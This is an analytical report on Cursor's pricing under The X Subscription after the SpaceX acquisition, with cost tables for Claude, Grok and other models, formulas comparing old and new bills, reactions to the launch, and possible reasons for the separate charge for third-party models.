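|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.60 | $0.36 | $1.20 | $3.16 | $63.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.80 | $0.36 | $0.60 | $1.76 | $35.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.40 | $0.18 | $0.30 | $0.88 | $17.60 |

Without caching, Opus 5.5 would process all two million input tokens afresh, and the task would cost $8.60 instead of $1.76. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus for fresh input and output but the same for cached input, so the task costs only 80 percent more with Fable.

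The formula leaves out the surcharge for storing text, which for five minutes of storage is a quarter of the input price. If the model stores all 200,000 fresh tokens, the task costs $3.56 with Fable, $1.96 with Opus and $0.98 with Sonnet. Twenty tasks then cost $71.20, $39.20 and $19.60. The calculations below use the lower figures without the surcharge, so actual bills could be 11 to 13 percent higher.

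This is a fairly large task. It would cost $2.65 at the prices of the older Opus 4.7, while tasks in the 358-task comparison mentioned earlier averaged $1.47 with that model. A developer whose tasks are closer to that average would pay a little over half the amounts in the table.

Cursor's prices for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 match Anthropic's. Cursor's price list of 23 November did not yet include Fable 5.2. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, costs $10 for input, $0.25 for cached input and $50 for output. The same task costs $3.95 with Fable 5.1, and 20 such tasks cost $79. Fast mode doubles the cost of a task with Opus 5.5 to $3.52.

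Once a subscriber has used up the weekly pool and has to buy credit, Grok can cost more than Sonnet. Grok 4.7 has low prices for fresh input and output, but its cached input costs $0.50 per million tokens, more than twice as much as with Opus. The example task would cost $1.48 in prepaid credit with Grok 4.7, which is 16 percent less than with Opus 5.5 but 68 percent more than with Sonnet 5.5. With Composer 2.5, it would cost about 54 cents.

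The Cursor Token Rate adds 51 cents to the cost of this task for teams, mostly because it also applies to cached input. The total rises 29 percent to $2.27 with Opus, and 58 percent to $1.39 with Sonnet.

### How do the old and new bills compare?

The comparison depends on four amounts: the monthly price of the standalone plan (P), the third-party usage it includes (A), the price of the new plan (Q), and the developer's third-party usage at list prices (U).

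old bill = P + max(0, U − A)

new bill = Q + U

difference = Q − P + min(U, A)

The old bill stays at P until usage exceeds the allowance, after which the developer pays list price for the excess, while the new bill increases with usage from the first token. Switching therefore costs the difference in subscription prices plus the value of the old allowance the developer was using.

Cursor's documentation from early 2026 listed a monthly allowance for third-party models of $20 on Pro, $70 on Pro+ and $400 on Ultra. With those figures, a developer who moves from Pro to Premium pays $10 more for the plan and loses up to $20 of allowance, so the total increase is between $10 and $30 a month. The price of Ultra stays at $200, so the increase for an Ultra subscriber equals their third-party usage, up to $400 a month.

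On Pro, the subscription fee counted toward usage, so a developer who used at least $20 of Claude paid only Claude's list price and in effect got the editor free. On Premium, the same developer pays Claude's list price plus $30.

#### What could change the result?

A is the least certain number in the formula because Cursor no longer publishes a minimum. On 9 September, two weeks after Cursor removed the minimum, ChangeRadar's *Cursor*, a record of Cursor's published prices, still listed Ultra with about 20 times the usage of Pro. That is the same ratio as $400 to $20, but both allowances could have shrunk by the same proportion.

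Cursor has also given some customers more than the documented amount. Its early 2026 documentation promised an unspecified bonus on top of each allowance. In the forum thread *The billing issue of Cursor*, a developer who paid $20 a month had $39.32 of included usage in the cycle that began on 3 January 2026. If all of that had been available for Claude, the developer could have run 20 Opus tasks for $20, and a move to Premium would have added $45.20 instead of $30. However, a user in *Subscription model :-) plus extra usage* said that Cursor sometimes allowed "free usage" beyond the monthly limit but did not guarantee it every month.

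Annual billing changes the difference in fees slightly, to $9 a month between Pro and Premium and about $7 a month between the old and new Ultra plans. Pro costs $192 a year and old Ultra $1,920, or $16 and $160 a month, according to token-plan.pages.dev, a site that lists AI subscriptions. On annual billing, Premium costs $25 a month and new Ultra about $167.

SpaceXSI also gives existing customers limited-time offers to switch, which appear in their billing settings. A discount would lower Q while it lasts but would not restore the Claude allowance.

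### Who gains and who loses?

Three kinds of user show how the choice of model affects what a developer pays. The first uses only Grok, the second splits tasks evenly between Grok and Opus 5.5, and the third uses only Opus 5.5. Each runs 20 tasks a month on Pro or 200 on Ultra, and the weekly pool covers the Grok tasks.

| User | Claude usage | Old bill | New bill | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
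| Pro to Premium, only Grok | $0 | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| Pro to Premium, half Claude | $17.60 | $20 | $47.60 | $27.60 |
| Pro to Premium, only Claude | $35.20 | $35.20 | $65.20 | $30 |
| Old Ultra to new Ultra, only Grok | $0 | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| Old Ultra to new Ultra, half Claude | $176 | $200 | $376 | $176 |
| Old Ultra to new Ultra, only Claude | $352 | $200 | $552 | $352 |

No one in the table pays less. The Grok users get more for their money, because SpaceXSI promises at least twice the coding usage with its own models. For the Pro subscriber, this is worth the extra $10 only if the old allowance was running out. At Cursor's price for Grok beyond the allowance, $10 covers about seven tasks of this size. Premium is therefore cheaper for someone who regularly exceeded Pro's Grok allowance by more than seven such tasks and can stay within the new one.

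A light Grok user can save money by choosing Plus, which costs $8 compared with $20 for Pro, although Cursor fixes the model settings and leaves out Cloud Agents. If Premium gives at least twice as much usage as Pro and four times as much as Plus, then Plus gives at least half as much as Pro. By the same reasoning, Super gives at least 60 percent of old Ultra's Grok usage for half the price.

The heavy Claude user is also better off without the new Ultra tier. Claude costs the same on Premium, Super and Ultra, and a larger Grok pool doesn't help someone who never uses Grok. On Premium, 200 Opus tasks would cost $382 instead of the $552 they cost on new Ultra, but that is still $182 more than on old Ultra. An old Ultra subscriber who moves to Premium saves money only if their Claude usage is below $170 a month and Premium's much smaller Grok pool is enough for the rest.

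Pro+ subscribers who move to Super pay $40 to $110 more. Those who move to Premium save up to $30 if they use less than $30 of Claude, and pay up to $40 more if they use $70 or more.

Small teams on the older Teams plan may pay less without changing how they work. Their price per seat falls from $40 to $30, but they lose $20 of included usage that covered all models. A seat with less than $10 of Claude usage becomes cheaper, while one with $20 or more costs $10 more than before.

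People who also pay for Grok separately have the strongest case for switching. A developer with Cursor Pro at $20 and SuperGrok at $30 pays $50 before any extra usage. Premium replaces both for $30, which leaves $20 for Claude credit, the same amount that Pro included. Even the Claude-only user in the table, if they also had SuperGrok, would pay $65.20 whether or not they switched. The comparison assumes that one shared pool is enough for both chat and coding.

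### How quickly did allowances run out?

Users' complaints suggest that some exhausted their standalone allowances quickly. The warning in TokenPlans' collection, that a $20 plan would last half a day, is plausible because a $20 allowance covers 11 of the example tasks with Opus 5.5 or five with Fable 5.1. A developer running several agents at once could use that up in a morning. By contrast, the Ultra subscriber's "small task" would have cost as much as 48 of the example tasks with Opus 5.5 if the allowance was still $400.

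Other coding tools with dollar allowances drew similar complaints. A GitHub Copilot subscriber reported that two requests to Sonnet 5.5 at maximum reasoning used up a month's allowance and almost $8 more. TokenPlans found the same pattern in unrelated communities, where customers were spending a fixed sum on expensive models at API prices. It warned that it quotes "the loudest voices rather than the average ones", so the comments can't show how many people ran out.

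Cursor's switch from dollars to tokens on its usage page made it harder for subscribers to check their own costs. In the thread that Bingojr started, Axel Trange objected that a token count means little when each model has a different price. Kris Gunnars had looked at the dollar breakdown several times a day. The X Subscription's billing page is clearer because it shows the remaining credit and what the subscriber has spent it on.

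### What are the alternatives for a Claude user?

A developer who wants to use Claude can keep a standalone Cursor plan, connect their own API key, or buy a Claude subscription and work in Claude Code. The table compares the monthly cost of each option with that of Premium for tasks on Opus 5.5.

| Option | 20 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone Cursor plan | $35.20 on Pro | $200 on Ultra |
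| Premium with prepaid credit | $65.20 | $382 |
| Premium with an own API key | $65.20 | $382 |
| Claude subscription with Claude Code | $20, estimated | $200 or less, estimated |

#### Keeping the standalone plan

For existing customers who want to keep using Claude in Cursor's own agents, the standalone plan is the cheapest. The best plan depends on usage. With the early 2026 allowances, Pro is the cheapest up to $60 of Claude usage a month, Pro+ is $10 cheaper than Pro from $70 upwards, and Ultra becomes the cheapest at $210.

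The saving depends on allowances that Cursor no longer states in dollars. If Cursor cut Ultra's pool from $400 to $100, 200 Opus tasks would cost $452, more than on Premium. On Pro, 20 Opus tasks would cost $55.20 even with no allowance, which is still $10 less than on Premium.

New customers cannot choose this option. For them, the comparison is between Premium and leaving Cursor's agents out of the work with Claude.

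#### Using an own API key

Developers who use their own Anthropic API key in Cursor save nothing on Opus or Sonnet, because Anthropic charges the same list price as Cursor. They also still need Premium to use the key, and it doesn't work in Cloud Agents or several other parts of the editor.

Using their own API key can be worthwhile for developers who want newer models. A developer could then use Fable 5.2 instead of Fable 5.1 and save 79 cents on each example task, or $15.80 on 20 tasks. They also wouldn't have to put money into Cursor credit that expires after a year.

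On a standalone plan, developers pay less if they use up the allowance before switching to a key. A Pro subscriber who ran all 20 Opus tasks through a key would pay $55.20 and leave the $20 allowance unused.

#### Using Claude Code on a Claude subscription

Claude subscriptions cost between $20 and $200 a month and include far more usage per dollar than any Cursor plan did. Anthropic limits usage per five-hour session and per week, with no fixed dollar allowance. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, runs in a terminal, including the one built into Cursor, so the developer can use it without changing editors.

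The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in June 2026 that these limits let a subscriber to the $200 Claude plan use $8,000 worth of tokens a month at API prices. That is 40 times the fee and 20 times what Cursor's old Ultra plan included for the same price. *'The math doesn't work'* (Caswell, 2026) described the result as an enormous discount on computing for heavy users of both Claude and ChatGPT.

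SemiAnalysis repeated the exercise in October with plans from nine companies, including SpaceXSI and Cursor. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) found that Anthropic's plans gave more than five times as much value as OpenAI's and called subscriptions in general "highly subsidized". *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the comparison of the $200 plans used Opus 5.5 for Anthropic and GPT-6.1 Sol for OpenAI.

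There is no equally direct figure for the $20 plan, but SemiAnalysis's profitability estimates allow a rough one. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports the firm's estimate that Anthropic breaks even when customers use 10 percent of the limit on its top plan, or 20 percent on its two lower plans. Ten percent of the top plan's $8,000 limit is $800, so usage worth $800 at list prices would cost Anthropic about as much as the plan's $200 fee, or a quarter of the list price. If that ratio also holds for the $20 plan, its fee covers the cost of $80 of usage. That is 20 percent of the limit, so the full limit would be worth about $400 a month.

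The $20 plan would still cover the smaller workload if it allowed only a tenth of the estimated usage. That would be $40, and the Opus tasks cost $35.20, but the developer would have to spread them over the month. A tenth of the estimate for the $200 plan is $800, more than twice what 200 Opus tasks cost at list prices. The tasks may use more or fewer tokens in Claude Code than in Cursor, because the two agents may send different content to the model.

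A developer who works in bursts could reach the weekly or five-hour limit much sooner than the monthly estimates suggest. Subscribers who have switched on usage credits can then continue, and Anthropic charges them standard API prices for the additional usage. After that, a Claude subscription works much like Premium with prepaid credit, except that the subscriber has already had the included usage.

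Access to the most expensive models can be more restricted. In July, Willison (2026) reported that subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 and would then need credits or another model. Anthropic had extended that arrangement only through 19 July, so plans may now include a different amount of Fable 5.2.

The discount may also shrink. Parekh reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI were trimming their subsidies before going public. But Megalaa and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's generous usage limits had repeatedly forced Anthropic to abandon planned cuts.

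A developer can use a Claude subscription alongside Cursor. Premium and a $20 Claude plan cost $50 a month, so a developer who needs more than $20 of Claude saves money by using Claude Code for that work and Cursor's agents for Grok. Plus and the same Claude plan cost $28, less than Premium alone. With either combination, the developer has to switch between two agents, and Claude is available in Cursor's own chat and Cloud Agents only with Premium and purchased credit.

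## How did DevOps.com and developers react?

*One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* (Smith, 2026), published on the trade site DevOps.com, presented The X Subscription as a way to put a developer's coding tool, chatbot and social media account on one bill. Other launch reports also led with the bundle, and at least one did not mention the separate charge for third-party models. But the charge was central to *Grok Is Killing Cursor* (Schmalbach, 2026), a complaint that a software developer published the day after the launch. It argued that developers had come to Cursor for its choice of models and were now losing that choice.

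### Did the launch coverage mention the charge?

Smith's article appeared on 15 October, three days after the launch, and opens by saying that SpaceX wants to be a single item in a developer's budget. "One bill" is accurate for subscribers who buy their Claude usage from SpaceXSI, although only the subscription fee is fixed. Developers who use their own API key still get a second bill.

General technology sites had presented the plan in much the same way two days earlier. The headlines of Moon's (2026) Engadget report, *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription*, and Shubham's (2026) GadgetBond report, *The X Subscription bundles Grok, Cursor, and X Premium into one plan*, both list Cursor alongside the other products. They are correct about the editor, which every tier includes, but a Cursor customer could easily take them to mean that the models are included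 too.

In the Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal, *X Launches Unified Subscription Bundling Grok, Cursor and Premium* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists the prices, the usage multiples and the refund for people who switch, but not the separate charge for Claude and other third-party models. It describes one allowance shared between Grok and Cursor, but doesn't mention that the allowance is restricted to SpaceXSI's and Cursor's own models. A reader could conclude that the allowance covers any model they pick in the editor.

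Kanchwala also wrote that SpaceXSI had not fully detailed which models each tier offers in Cursor. SpaceXSI had not fully explained some settings and limits, but it had stated the rule for third-party models the day before.

The rule is easy to miss in the announcement. SpaceXSI put it in two sentences below a description of the shared pool and left it out of the table that compares the plans. That table describes Premium as having the benefits of Cursor Pro, which included third-party usage. Cursor explains the rule much more clearly in its documentation, where the plan table has a separate column for third-party models.

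The charge also matters less to some of these reports' intended readers. People who had paid only for X Premium+ or SuperGrok never had a Claude allowance in Cursor, so they lose nothing under the new plan. X Premium+ subscribers who move to Premium pay less and gain a code editor.

### What advice did developers get?

In *What The X Subscription bundle means for developers*, Owen (2026) advised readers to keep their current plans until they could see exactly what the new tier included. Owen was writing for Pickuma, a site that earns commission on some of its links, and based the article on TechCrunch's report of 13 October.

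According to Owen, TechCrunch reported that the newest Grok models start at the $30 Premium tier. Owen treated this as the deciding rule for developers, but the rule doesn't hold in Cursor, where the $8 Plus tier includes Grok 4.7 with some restrictions. Claude does require Premium, but Owen left third-party models out of the verdict and the list of changes.

The advice to wait is still sound for Claude users. A Pro subscriber who switches loses the Claude allowance, and SpaceXSI did not promise in its announcement that customers can return to an old plan.

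Owen also noted that existing users upgrade through their X settings, so a developer's coding tool could end up on the bill for a social media account, which may be awkward to charge to an employer. Owen suggested that teams wait for details, because TechCrunch had described only the individual plans. Some of those details were already public, including that SpaceXSI sells team seats with consolidated billing, company sign-on and administrator controls.

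Cursor recommends Premium for developers who are new to agents, Super for those who use them daily, and Ultra for those who run several at once. This advice works for Grok users, but not for someone who runs Claude agents every day, since no tier includes Claude usage.

### Why did Schmalbach object?

Schmalbach has an interest here because he is building his own AI coding tool, which he mentions in the article. He doesn't dismiss Grok, and had written in July that it was "back". He complains that the plan steers developers towards Grok for work that other models do better.

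His main evidence comes from CursorBench, a benchmark that Cursor built from real sessions in its editor. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3 percent at its best setting and cost $6.01 per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.0 percent at high effort and cost $3.97. Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 also beat Grok at their top settings. SpaceX owns the company that publishes these results, so they are unlikely to be biased in Claude's favour.

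Grok 4.7 is cheaper than Opus for a Premium subscriber while the weekly pool lasts. Once the pool is empty, Opus is both better and cheaper at these settings. Grok usually costs less than Opus for the same number of tokens, so it probably used considerably more tokens on the benchmark.

Schmalbach thinks users miss new versions of Composer, Cursor's inexpensive coding model, even more than they miss Claude. Composer 2.5 came out on 18 May, and Cursor had not released a successor by the time he wrote, though three new versions of Grok had reached the editor since then. He says many people used Composer for everyday coding, but this is his impression and he gives no usage figures.

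Schmalbach overstates the loss when he writes that the new plans include usage for Grok only and that Plus has only Grok, because Composer 2.5 is also available on Plus and draws on the same pool. By his figures, a CursorBench task costs $0.68 with Composer and $3.49 with Grok 4.7 at medium effort, the setting that Plus subscribers get. If Cursor deducts usage in proportion to these costs, the same pool covers about five times as many tasks with Composer. He accepts that Composer is not among the strongest models, so this helps mainly with routine work.

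### How did Cursor's staff respond?

Cursor's staff confirmed the charge in the company's forum thread about the launch. Schmalbach quotes them as saying there is "no included allowance for third-party models" on Premium, Super or Ultra, and that customers pay for Claude "starting with the first request". This matches Cursor's documentation.

The reply he links to is number 47 in the thread, so the launch had already prompted a fairly long discussion by 13 October. The number of posts doesn't measure how many of the writers objected, and one person can post many times.

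Staff answers left more doubt about what will happen to existing customers. Earlier the same day, Schmalbach (2026) wrote in *Did Anthropic Just Lose Its Biggest Customer?* that current subscribers keep their included Claude usage until they switch. About ninety minutes later, he added in *Grok Is Killing Cursor* that they can keep their old plans "for now", but that Cursor says it will move them over later.

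This sounds different from the official promises. SpaceXSI tells existing subscribers that "nothing changes", and Cursor writes that the old plans "keep working as they are". Neither company gives an end date or says its promise is permanent, so a later move would not strictly contradict them. The difference matters most to subscribers on the old Ultra plan, who have the largest Claude allowance to lose.

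Kanchwala wrote that SpaceXSI had not clarified whether it would keep selling Cursor as a standalone product. It will not do so for new individual customers.

### Did users welcome the larger Grok allowance?

Some users had welcomed a separate allowance for Grok before the launch. On the day Grok 4.5 came out in July, Johnny_Lee1 asked in the Cursor forum post *Grok 4.5 pricing for subscription plans* why the model was using up his allowance for models charged at API prices. Staff replied that this had been a brief error during the release, that they had corrected it, and that Grok now drew on the pool for Cursor's own models.

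A user in the thread called the result "awesome", compared it to "a whole new token pool of frontier power", and expected it to relieve the pressure from heavy use of Fable and Opus.

That praise was for a plan with both a Grok pool and a separate Claude allowance. A developer could use Grok for routine tasks and save Claude for harder ones. Under The X Subscription, the promised Grok pool is larger but there is no Claude allowance, so the July comment is poor evidence that the same user would like the new plan. A developer who had run out of Grok usage but rarely used Claude would have a better reason to welcome the change.

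### Did customers switch or leave?

Schmalbach predicts that many Cursor users will stop using Claude, because most people choose a model that is included over one that costs extra from the first request. He also thinks Cursor is still an Anthropic customer but no longer its biggest. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger wrote in January 2025 that Cursor was "without a doubt" Anthropic's largest customer. According to Schmalbach, Anthropic earned nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue from two customers.

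The prediction is plausible, but he published it one day after the launch, without figures for Claude use in Cursor. Sanger's statement was also 21 months old by then. Any fall in demand would probably be gradual, since subscribers on the standalone plans still have their Claude allowance and have no reason to use less of it. Anthropic would keep part of the business if developers left Cursor for Claude Code, because they would pay Anthropic directly.

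*Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 29 July that earlier price increases at Cursor were already driving companies to Anthropic's agent. Others were using open-source harnesses instead of either product. A harness is the software that gives a model its files and tools and runs it step by step. At best, these harnesses cut AI coding bills by 97 percent.

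Individual subscribers were also complaining before the launch. In the 14 discussion threads that TokenPlans collected, talk of cancelling was loudest among customers with dollar allowances like Cursor's. The subscriber who had warned that the $20 plan would last half a day also called it "literally the worst deal on the market". The new plan removes the Claude allowance that subscribers had complained was too small.

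None of these accounts includes the number of customers who switched to The X Subscription, kept an old plan or cancelled. Some customers were already dissatisfied or leaving before 12 October, so counting cancellations after that date would not isolate the effect of the new charge. A better test would compare Claude use among subscribers who switched with use among similar subscribers who kept their old plans.

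## What does the separate charge show about SpaceXSI's plans for Cursor?

The separate charge suggests that SpaceXSI wants to keep selling other companies' models in Cursor but no longer wants to pay for them out of subscription fees. It also gives developers a reason to use Grok and leaves SpaceXSI with fewer promises it would have to break if a supplier withdrew its models. All three explanations can be true at once. SpaceXSI's announcement gave no reason for the charge, so we have to look for evidence in the plan's terms and in how Cursor treats Grok and its rivals elsewhere.

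SpaceXSI appears to be keeping rivals' models in the editor. Cursor took the name Grok Build on 30 November 2026 and kept its third-party models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与SpaceX达成协议，前者AI模型将接入Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report. The name already belonged to a separate SpaceXSI coding tool, which runs in a terminal and now accompanies the editor. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement to supply its models, including Astra. The deal reversed the cutoff OpenAI had announced in August, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026).

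### What does a request cost SpaceX?

If the subscription fee covered the login-page exchange described earlier, SpaceX would owe Anthropic up to $1.00 when the user chose Claude Opus 5.5, but would owe no other model maker anything when the user chose Grok 4.7. The Grok exchange would take up time on computers that SpaceX controls, and if those computers would otherwise be idle, the extra cost would be mostly electricity.

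The machines may not be idle, because SpaceX also rents out computing capacity. In *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, Asplund puts its contracts at $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic and $920 million a month from Google. A machine that runs Grok for Cursor subscribers can't be rented out at the same time, so Grok usage may cost SpaceX rent. But SpaceX can choose how to divide its own capacity, while the price of Claude is up to Anthropic.

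That difference limits what Cursor can offer. If Cursor included as much Claude usage as Anthropic's $200 subscription does, it could owe Anthropic up to $8,000 a month for a single heavy subscriber, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, minus any negotiated discount. SpaceXSI can offer comparable usage for the price only with models it runs itself.

### Does SpaceXSI want to stop paying rivals?

Cursor had a strong financial reason to change its plans. Asplund estimates that its gross margin before the sale was about minus 20 percent, meaning it spent about $1.20 providing its service for each dollar of revenue. At Asplund's figure of $4 billion in annualised revenue, that would be a loss of about $800 million a year before research, marketing and other overheads. These are an outside analyst's estimates, and they don't separate the bills from Anthropic and OpenAI from the cost of running Composer.

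The old allowances show how such losses could arise. The table assumes that a subscriber used the whole third-party allowance documented in early 2026 and that Cursor paid list price for it.

| Standalone plan | Monthly fee | Cost of third-party models | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Pro+ | $60 | $70 | −$10 |
| Ultra | $200 | $400 | −$200 |

Cursor would have needed a 50 percent discount from its suppliers to break even on such an Ultra subscriber, and that excludes the cost of Grok and Composer. Many subscribers presumably used less than their full allowance, which would have offset some of the loss.

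Under The X Subscription, SpaceXSI can spend the whole fee on its own costs. Subscribers buy credit before they use Claude, so SpaceXSI has the money before it owes Anthropic for the request. Individuals pay no stated markup, which suggests that SpaceXSI wants to recover its costs more than to profit from Claude. It could still make a profit if it pays Anthropic less than list price.

Some of the terms fit this explanation less well. Cursor counts every Cost mode request against the weekly pool, so SpaceXSI pays if one goes to a third-party model. It can limit that cost because SpaceXSI, not the subscriber, picks the model.

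SpaceXSI also lets existing customers stay on the standalone plans, where it still pays for their Claude allowance. If it urgently needed to end this cost, it would have moved everyone at once. Closing the plans only to new customers reduces the cost more slowly and avoids giving current subscribers a reason to leave. Cursor can also reduce the allowance, since it no longer publishes a minimum.

SpaceXSI could have limited its costs per subscriber with a fixed allowance, so saving money doesn't explain why the new plans include no Claude usage at all. If Premium included $10 of third-party usage, SpaceXSI would owe suppliers at most $10 out of a $30 fee. Setting the allowance at zero also made Grok the only major model family that Premium subscribers can use without paying extra.

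### Does SpaceXSI want developers to move to Grok?

SpaceX bought Cursor partly for its customers. Tunguz, a technology investor, argued in April that a company needs computing power, models and distribution to win in coding agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all three. SpaceX had the computing power and Cursor had the distribution. Grok's popularity had collapsed earlier in the year.

Asplund's revenue estimates show the same imbalance, putting Grok's AI revenue at about $500 million in 2025, compared with Cursor's $4 billion a year at the time of the acquisition. The figures cover different periods, but Cursor was clearly the larger business. If a modest share of its customers moved their daily work to Grok, SpaceXSI would gain far more coding use than it had won on its own.

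The plan's terms encourage that move. SpaceXSI promises at least twice as much coding usage with its own models as on comparable Cursor plans. It wouldn't need to do this if it only wanted to stop paying for Claude. Premium subscribers also pay nothing extra for Grok requests until the pool runs out, but they pay for every Claude request.

The restrictions on Plus are harder to explain as a way to save money. SpaceXSI could sell Claude to Plus subscribers at list price without subsidising it. It also bars subscribers from using their own API keys, even though Anthropic or OpenAI would bill them directly. SpaceXSI may want Plus subscribers to try Grok, or it may want people who need more choice to pay $30. The second reason is common in subscription pricing, and it would also explain why Plus leaves out Cloud Agents, which run on SpaceXSI's own models too.

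Team plans favour Grok more directly. Cursor charges its token rate on most third-party requests, even when a company uses its own key and Cursor pays nothing for the model. The fee could cover preparing and passing on each request, but Grok requests need similar work and carry no fee. Cursor also exempts some inexpensive third-party models, so the fee doesn't depend only on who owns the model.

#### Default settings

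Cursor began steering some users towards Grok in July, after it had agreed to the sale but before SpaceX owned it. In the forum thread *Grok re-enables itself after being disabled in Settings*, a user had turned Grok off and selected Claude Fable 5 for a new chat. When the user sent a command, Cursor turned Grok back on and used it.

A Cursor staff member called this a bug, but said that Cursor sometimes nudged users in new chats towards the recommended model, then Grok 4.5, and that no setting turned this off. Cursor later released a version in which disabled models stayed off. One user of that version reported that Auto still sent requests to Grok, and staff asked for details of any further cases.

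The nudge was deliberate, but staff called overriding a user's explicit choice a mistake. In another thread, *Stop switching my default model to grok*, staff wrote that Cursor "can sometimes set Grok as the default model". They told users to change the Default Model setting to Last Used and restart the editor. A user replied that the behaviour seemed manipulative.

Defaults also make claims about Grok's popularity harder to assess. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), published three weeks after Grok 4.6 came out, described "meaningful adoption" of the model in Cursor and called it underestimated, but gave no usage figures. Developers may have liked Grok 4.6, but Cursor had also doubled its included usage and was steering some new chats towards its own models, so adoption alone is weak evidence of quality.

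#### Automatic model selection

Cursor Router, the system behind Auto's Balance and Intelligence modes, always includes Grok among its models. When it launched in July, it worked only for companies that allowed Grok 4.5. Cursor said the router needed a capable but inexpensive model for requests that didn't require a more powerful one. According to Cursor's *Changelog*, the router was on by default for Teams plans.

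The router also hides the name of the chosen model unless an administrator shows it. Cursor recommends hiding it so that people judge the answer and not the brand. Hiding the name could win over developers who would otherwise dismiss Grok. It also makes it harder for developers to notice if the router starts choosing Grok more often.

The router works partly because Cursor can use rivals' models for difficult tasks. In *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, O'Keefe and Volkov report that Intelligence mode satisfied users more than Fable did, at 68 percent lower cost, and that Balance mode outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 at 41 percent lower cost. Cursor was measuring its own product, but if these results are right, SpaceXSI has a commercial reason to keep a range of models, since a router with only Grok and Composer would have fewer strengths to combine.

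### Does SpaceXSI want to depend less on its suppliers?

OpenAI's August notice and Anthropic's earlier restrictions on Windsurf showed that a supplier can withdraw its models from an editor because of who owns the editor. The separate charge reduces the damage if this happens. If Anthropic withdrew Claude from a $200 plan that included it, subscribers would lose part of what their fee paid for, whereas under The X Subscription they would lose only an optional purchase.

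To depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI, SpaceXSI also needs models that developers will accept instead, and it was working on those well before the new plan. In a June statement that Fortune (2026) quoted, SpaceX said it had been training a model with Cursor "for the past few months". IDC (2026) saw access to SpaceX's computers as Cursor's most important gain from the deal, because Cursor could now build a coding model to compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

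The first result was Grok 4.5, which Cursor called "our most powerful model yet" and the first it had built for more than software engineering, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk described it as comparable to Claude Opus but faster and cheaper. Grok 4.6 followed in August, the week SpaceX completed the acquisition.

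For Grok 4.7, the companies started from a larger base model and ran reinforcement learning for longer, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. They chose more problems that take many hours. They also trained the model to work with Grok Bot, so Cursor's expertise now supports SpaceXSI's general assistant as well as the editor.

Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* compares the model with two that it might have to replace:

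| Test | Grok 4.7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0, software engineering | 46.3% | 51.8% | 41.7% |
| DeepSWE 1.1, software engineering | 71.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, long tasks in a terminal | 37.6% | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| EEBench, electrical engineering | 64.0% | 56.4% | 39.4% |

Based on these results, Grok could do much of the work that developers give to GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be a weaker substitute for Fable, which leads by 20 percentage points on long terminal tasks. SpaceXSI therefore has more to lose if Anthropic leaves Cursor than it had when OpenAI gave notice.

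This explanation doesn't fully account for the new agreement with OpenAI. If SpaceXSI had wanted to free Cursor from outside suppliers as quickly as possible, it could have let OpenAI leave. Instead it brought back a competitor's models and gained access to Astra. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026), a Reuters report, also presents the deal as a reversal of OpenAI's plan. With more suppliers, Cursor depends less on any one of them. The separate charge makes adding suppliers cheaper for SpaceXSI, because subscriptions don't have to cover Astra's cost.

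Anthropic and SpaceX also depend on each other outside Cursor. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic's computing contract would bring SpaceX $15 billion a year, far more than Asplund's estimate of Cursor's revenue. IDC suggested that access to these computers helps explain why Anthropic kept supplying Cursor after treating Windsurf differently, though Asplund notes that the computing contracts can be terminated. SpaceX also has reason not to antagonise such a large customer by shutting Claude out of Cursor.

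### How do other coding tools treat rivals' models?

The X Subscription combines two business models. Cursor includes its owner's models in the fee, much as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their coding agents. It also sells competing models, as GitHub does in Copilot.

| Tool | Owner | What the subscription covers | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, on The X Subscription | SpaceX | Weekly usage of Grok and Composer | Extra, at list price, from Premium up |
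| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | Monthly credits for a choice of models | Paid from the same credits |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Claude usage up to set limits | Not included |
| Codex | OpenAI | OpenAI usage up to set limits | Not included |

Copilot's plans are the closest to Cursor's old ones. On paid individual plans, GitHub includes base credits that match the subscription price and promises not to change that amount. It also adds a "flex allotment" that it can adjust as model prices change. Subscribers can spend their allowance on Claude, at a higher rate than on cheaper models.

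GitHub can therefore limit its costs without excluding rivals from the allowance. The adjustable part protects GitHub if models become more expensive, and the fixed part gives customers a minimum they can rely on. SpaceXSI could have adopted a similar system, and the fact that it chose not to is some of the best evidence that it wanted to favour Grok as well as control costs.

OpenAI treats its own models much as SpaceXSI treats Grok. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, all of which include Codex. Customers who reach their limits can buy credits, but OpenAI always applies the included usage first, according to its *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*. Anthropic does the same with Claude Code. Subscribers to either company who want a rival's model have to pay for it elsewhere.

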